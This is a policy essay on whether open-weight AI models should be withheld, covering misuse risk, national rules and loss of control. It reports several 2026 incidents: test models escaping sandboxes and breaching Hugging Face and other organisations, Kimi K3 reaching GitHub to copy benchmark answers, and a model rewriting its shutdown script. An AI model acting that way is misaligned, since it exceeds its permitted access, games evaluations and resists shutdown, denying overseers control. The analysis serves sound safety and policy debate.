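The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AI safety advocates should not use their influence to restrict open weights in advance. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says he is neutral on open weights, which he expects to prove unsustainable in the long run. He values AI that belongs to its user rather than to a company, and would rather let events settle the matter.

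Alexander argues that governments dislike paying to prepare for disasters and tend to overreact once one has begun. Preventive campaigns therefore take a lot of resources and often fail, so he thinks people should save them for dangers where the first visible harm would come too late. He includes takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not misuse of open weights.

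Alexander expects criminal hackers to cause billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed. Defenders might also cope, in which case no ban would be needed. He points out that most people who have attempted biological attacks were incompetent, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An early attack might then kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to make governments act.

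He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attack, and therefore no warning, between the first small increase in effectiveness and the thousandfold one.

A rough calculation shows that the chance of a warning depends on how fast effectiveness grows and how often attempts occur. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years. If attempts occurred at random, once every two years on average, the chance of none in that time would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If effectiveness doubled every month, the increase would take nine months and the chance of no warning would rise to 69%. Alexander replies that AI would also increase the number of attempts, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough. Doubling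 the number of attempts in the faster case would lower the chance of no warning from 69% to 47%, which is still high.

The early harm would also have to be traceable to an open-weight model, because people will ban these models after an attack only if they know that one was involved. Investigators often can't establish that, as with the October 2026 wave of vulnerabilities.

Another problem with a late ban is that it stops only future releases. Existing copies stay in use, and improved harnesses can make them more dangerous. Alexander's essay does not address this in detail. The risk from existing copies may be tolerable if the model behind the first small attack is only slightly useful to terrorists, but it may not be if governments take a year to agree on a ban and developers publish several stronger models in the meantime.

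For hacking, events have so far supported Alexander's view that harm would arrive gradually enough for people to respond. His argument is much weaker for biology, where the first warning could be a successful attack. His own counterargument seems to me reason enough to treat the two differently.

### Whether rules could lengthen the delay

The delay ends when any developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the withheld one, so a rule lengthens the delay only if it binds the developer who would have published first. Suppose a Chinese company would publish a matching model after six months and an American company after twelve. A rule that binds only American companies would leave the delay at six months, while one that binds only Chinese companies would extend it to twelve.

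The strongest open-weight models come mostly from China, but the American lead over China is not the same as the lag between open and closed models. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article also quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who warns that Chinese companies may have very good models they keep private. If those companies released fewer of their models, attackers elsewhere would wait longer for capable ones, even if China's own progress had not slowed.

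| Rule | Whom it binds | What it assumes the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing framework | Nobody, since developers choose whether to take part | The weights, until government testers have finished |
| EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based | The weights before release and, for some duties, afterwards |
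| China's draft export ban | Chinese developers, if the government adopts it | Who outside China can get the model |

The American framework grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government early access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not cover open-weight models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. Both articles described plans, and it remains unclear which applied on 4 December.

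The exemption would have been hard to justify on safety grounds, because developers can't correct a mistake in an open-weight model after they release it. But a voluntary test delays publication only if the developer agrees to wait, and Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models to the US government. The government has stronger powers but has hesitated to use them. Krikorian wrote in the introduction to the September edition of Mozilla's report that the government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

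The EU AI Act, which is binding law, frees developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and test them, including against attacks. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

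*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that developers lose control of open-weight models on release, which makes systemic risk harder to reduce. For instance, they can no longer carry out their duties on theft and recall. The Act is therefore most useful before publication, when a developer that can't show it has reduced the risk has a legal reason to wait.

Some leading open-weight models also fell below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, a little over half the threshold, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The presumption does not apply to models below the threshold, though the Commission can designate them individually. Larger models such as Kimi K3 should qualify. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active weight per token. Kimi K3 uses 104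 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount of training for a leading model.

China's proposal could have the largest effect on the lag. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment abroad. The plan was still a draft in mid-November, but Chinese developers had already begun to release models with weaker offensive abilities or, in Alibaba's case, to withhold the weights of a flagship model.

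If the final rule treats publishing weights on a global website as an export, it would restrict the Chinese companies that are most likely to release a model matching the best closed ones. An American or European developer could then be the first to release one, though probably later than a Chinese company would have. Safety may not be Beijing's only motive. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that the Chinese government increasingly regards hacking ability as a strategic asset. An export ban fits both aims, because it would keep new models from criminals abroad while leaving them available to China's state-backed hackers.

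## Whether the argument covers models that act on their own

Holding weights back for a few months keeps them from hackers and terrorists during that time. It is less clear that the delay protects anyone from a model that acts against its operators' wishes, because the operators usually want to stop the model and they control the machines it runs on.

### Who applies the safeguards

Some safety plans assume that a model may be untrustworthy, because training may have given it unintended aims that tests missed. These plans rely on the model's operator to limit what it can do, monitor its actions and stop it if something goes wrong. An operator can do all of this without having trained the model. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model can decide which records the model may open, log its actions and switch the machines off.

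A safeguard against misuse works only if someone other than the user controls it, because the user is the adversary. When the risk is loss of control, the operator normally wants the safeguards to work, including the restraint that developers build into the weights. A fraudster will train away a model's refusals, but a hospital has no reason to remove training that makes the model keep to its instructions. The hospital may still remove it by accident. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure code found that the models also became hostile on unrelated subjects.

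Release therefore leaves control possible but moves the duty from one developer to every operator.

| | Closed model inside the developer's company | Closed model used by a customer | Open-weight model on private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who limits what the model may do | The developer | The customer, within the developer's rules | The operator |
| Who can watch it | The developer | The customer, and the developer where it can read the traffic | The operator |
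| Who can stop it | The developer | Either of them | The operator, for its own copy only |
| Who can correct the model | The developer | The developer, for all customers at once | The operator, or the developer by publishing a new version that operators may ignore |

Hosted access also leaves much of the oversight to the customer. If a company lets an agent delete files and the agent deletes the wrong ones, the developer may not be able to detect the mistake. But the developer can act as a second check, and it can suspend a faulty model for every customer.

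The second check matters most where operators are careless. Suppose 1,000 organisations run agents built on the same open-weight model. At each of 950 of them, competent staff keep the chance of a serious incident to 0.01% a year, and at each of the other 50 it is 2%. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 67%. It would still be 64% if the careful organisations had no incidents at all. If the model were hosted and its developer stopped four out of five incidents before they became serious, the chance would fall to about 20%. These numbers are invented, and a flaw in the shared weights could cause many incidents at once. But the least careful operators would account for most of the risk under a wide range of assumptions.

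Operators may be careless because they lack staff who understand the model, or because monitoring costs money and slows the work down. A few don't want safeguards at all. In April 2023, someone anonymously built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Models at the time were far too weak for it to do any damage. Still, a developer planning a release can't assume that every operator will want to stay in control.

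The law gives this duty to some operators. Under the EU's code of practice, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the altered model, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains. This rule does not cover the many operators who run a model unchanged or change it only slightly.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The developer of a closed model is also an operator, and it often runs models more capable than any it sells. Two disclosures by OpenAI in July 2026 show how effective its control was in practice.

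OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Persistence makes such a model useful but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. It also let users see more of what the model was doing and gave them more control over it, then restored limited access.

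This is close to how controlled deployment is supposed to work. A small group found the problem, and one decision stopped all use of the model while OpenAI dealt with it. If the weights had been public, each operator would have had to discover the failures and decide whether to stop. They would also have had to build or obtain the new monitoring, because it is separate from the weights.

### The attack on Hugging Face

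The second case was much less reassuring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that several of its models gained access to the internet during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

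OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any point, since they were running on its computers, but it did not notice in time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

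Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 July the company announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent and had reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

*While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026) argues that companies could contain such incidents quickly because they controlled the models. That is only partly true here, because warnings were missed and Hugging Face helped contain the incident. OpenAI's control was more useful afterwards, when it could keep the research model out of use, change how it ran tests, and work out what had happened from its own records. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the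 security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were assessing the models' behaviour. Hugging Face could also hold a known company responsible. If an anonymous operator had been running an open-weight model, investigators might have found neither the records nor the operator.

OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better security would have confined the models, but better-aligned models would not have tried to attack anyone in the first place. An open-weight developer can work on alignment before release, which benefits every honest operator. Security depends on each operator's competence, and most operators are far less competent at it than OpenAI.

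### Other tests that went wrong

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. Like OpenAI, it could stop the tests and keep the models out of further ones, but it could not undo the intrusions. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* links the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside testing company. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description of its own tests as internal. If the report is right about Anthropic and Meta, they depended on an outside company to confine their own models.

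In a similar case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models took actions nobody had sanctioned during one of its own cyber evaluations, and that the activity reached the developer platform GitHub. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so the models did not escape, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI said that the public cannot buy the models in that form and that there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

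All these incidents occurred in tests, often with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they are poor evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are better evidence about operators, because some of the most expert in the world still gave their models more freedom than was safe. A small company running a comparable open-weight model would probably do worse, though it would also have fewer agents and less computing power.

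### Kimi K3's visit to GitHub

On 6 August 2026, ten days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the American startup Frontier Security reported that the model had left a test environment. Frontier Security had built the environment using Inspect, a free testing program that AISI publishes, but early coverage, such as The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), described it as a British government environment. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software.

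Frontier Security was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. It expected the environment to be isolated, but the network settings allowed some outside connections. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for the solutions instead of working them out. It attacked nobody, and the researchers call its behaviour "specification gaming", which means achieving the measured goal in a way the tester did not intend.

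The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but said that Kimi K3's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than those of American models. He also considered the episode more worrying in one respect than the American ones, because anyone can run Kimi K3 as it is, whereas the American models were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered (The Next Web, *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026).

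The episode does not show that Kimi K3 is less restrained than closed models, because the American models were doing different tasks under different conditions, and some did far more damage. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites AISI research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach an objective. Such cheating seems to be common among current models, whoever makes them and whether or not their weights are public.

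The Next Web adds that a model that will take such a shortcut does what a malicious user would want. This confuses misuse with loss of control. A criminal wants a model that follows his instructions, and one that ignores its limits may cause him trouble too. Kimi K3's behaviour is a bigger problem for an honest company that assumes its agent is offline without checking. AISI's reply to Frontier Security leaves that company responsible for its own settings, and with an open-weight model there may be no one else to notice the mistake.

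### The dispute over evidence

Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their framework because they lacked evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still treat loss of control as a danger, since the framework adopts red lines for it from an earlier framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The incidents of summer 2026 give this position some support, because the most serious ones involved closed models. But evidence about open-weight models is harder to get. The public learned about OpenAI's agents because the victim announced the attack and the company had records to investigate. Someone running an open-weight model privately may not notice if their agent does something similar, and has little reason to report it if they do, so a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that few have occurred.

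The framework also treats parts of the problem as accidents. It lists an ability to game monitoring among the flaws that can spread from a popular model to the products built on it. It also covers the unexpected behaviour that community fine-tuning can produce. An agent with either problem could end up outside its operator's control, so accidents are hard to separate from loss of control.

In the shutdown test that Concordia AI reported in November, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its script far more often without the provider's safeguards. This is some evidence that the argument should cover the danger of models acting on their own. But an operator could add its own safeguards, and such a test may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary work.

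Other people who work on AI safety think loss of control in open-weight models is a serious danger that nobody has a workable plan for. They disagree with the common view that this is mainly a problem for the leading closed developers. On this view, those developers have the most capable models, so they will encounter dangerous behaviour first and everyone else will have time to respond. The table compares each step of this reasoning with the events of 2026.

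| What has to happen | Why it might not | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A closed developer recognises the danger | No agreed standard says which behaviour is serious enough | OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the July attack |
| It tells the public | Disclosure can hurt its business | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts, but OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
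| Open-weight developers hold back similar models | Some favour release on principle, and one release is enough | Moonshot published Kimi K3 six days after OpenAI's announcement; in December DeepSeek adopted a policy that covers loss of control |
| Governments step in if developers do not | Rules would have to apply worldwide and within months | The EU had binding duties and China a draft export ban, but no rule covered every country |

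The claim that no plan exists is weaker now than it was in early 2025. DeepSeek's policy would ordinarily keep a model closed if it matched the leading closed models in abilities relevant to loss of control, and the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks. But both measures work before publication, and neither gives anyone a way to stop a dangerous model once a careless operator is running it in another country.

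Some people in the field are less worried, for two reasons. First, a dangerous agent needs computers to run on, and the leading companies and governments have most of the advanced chips. Kimi K3's hardware requirements are consistent with this argument, although most organisations could afford to rent enough chips to run one copy. Second, well-controlled models at the leading companies could help defend against badly controlled ones elsewhere. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend against OpenAI's agents, which shows that AI can help with such a defence, though in that case the badly controlled models belonged to a leading company. Both reasons assume that open-weight models stay behind the leading companies' models, and in hacking they are only months behind.

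### Outside testing against permanent release

Publishing a model gives more people a chance to find its faults. Frontier Security needed no permission to study Kimi K3 or to publish what it found, and other firms can repeat the test with better settings. By contrast, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack emerged inside OpenAI in May, and the public learned this only on 26 August, from the company's report. METR and Redwood Research could study the agents because OpenAI agreed to let them, but no outsider can test the research model independently.

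Access to the weights also lets researchers look for signs that a model is hiding something, though they can do much of that work on already public models. Governments can test for such behaviour before release, but when the government bodies CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3, they concentrated on its hacking ability, which is separate from whether it stays within the limits an operator sets.

Finding a fault helps only if operators can act on it, and in Kimi K3's case they can. Frontier Security recommends blocking network access by default, allowing only the connections a task needs, and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. Operators can do all of this without Moonshot's help, but many will never hear the advice, and Moonshot cannot make them follow it.

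For models at about Kimi K3's level, loss of control is a weaker reason to withhold weights than misuse. Most operators want the safeguards, the reported harm from open-weight models acting on their own is slight, and outside testing is beneficial. The case for withholding gets much stronger if a model can keep itself running without its operator. A closed model would still have to obtain its weights, which the developer guards, while an open model's weights are already available. One badly run copy could then cause widespread harm, however careful the other operators were.
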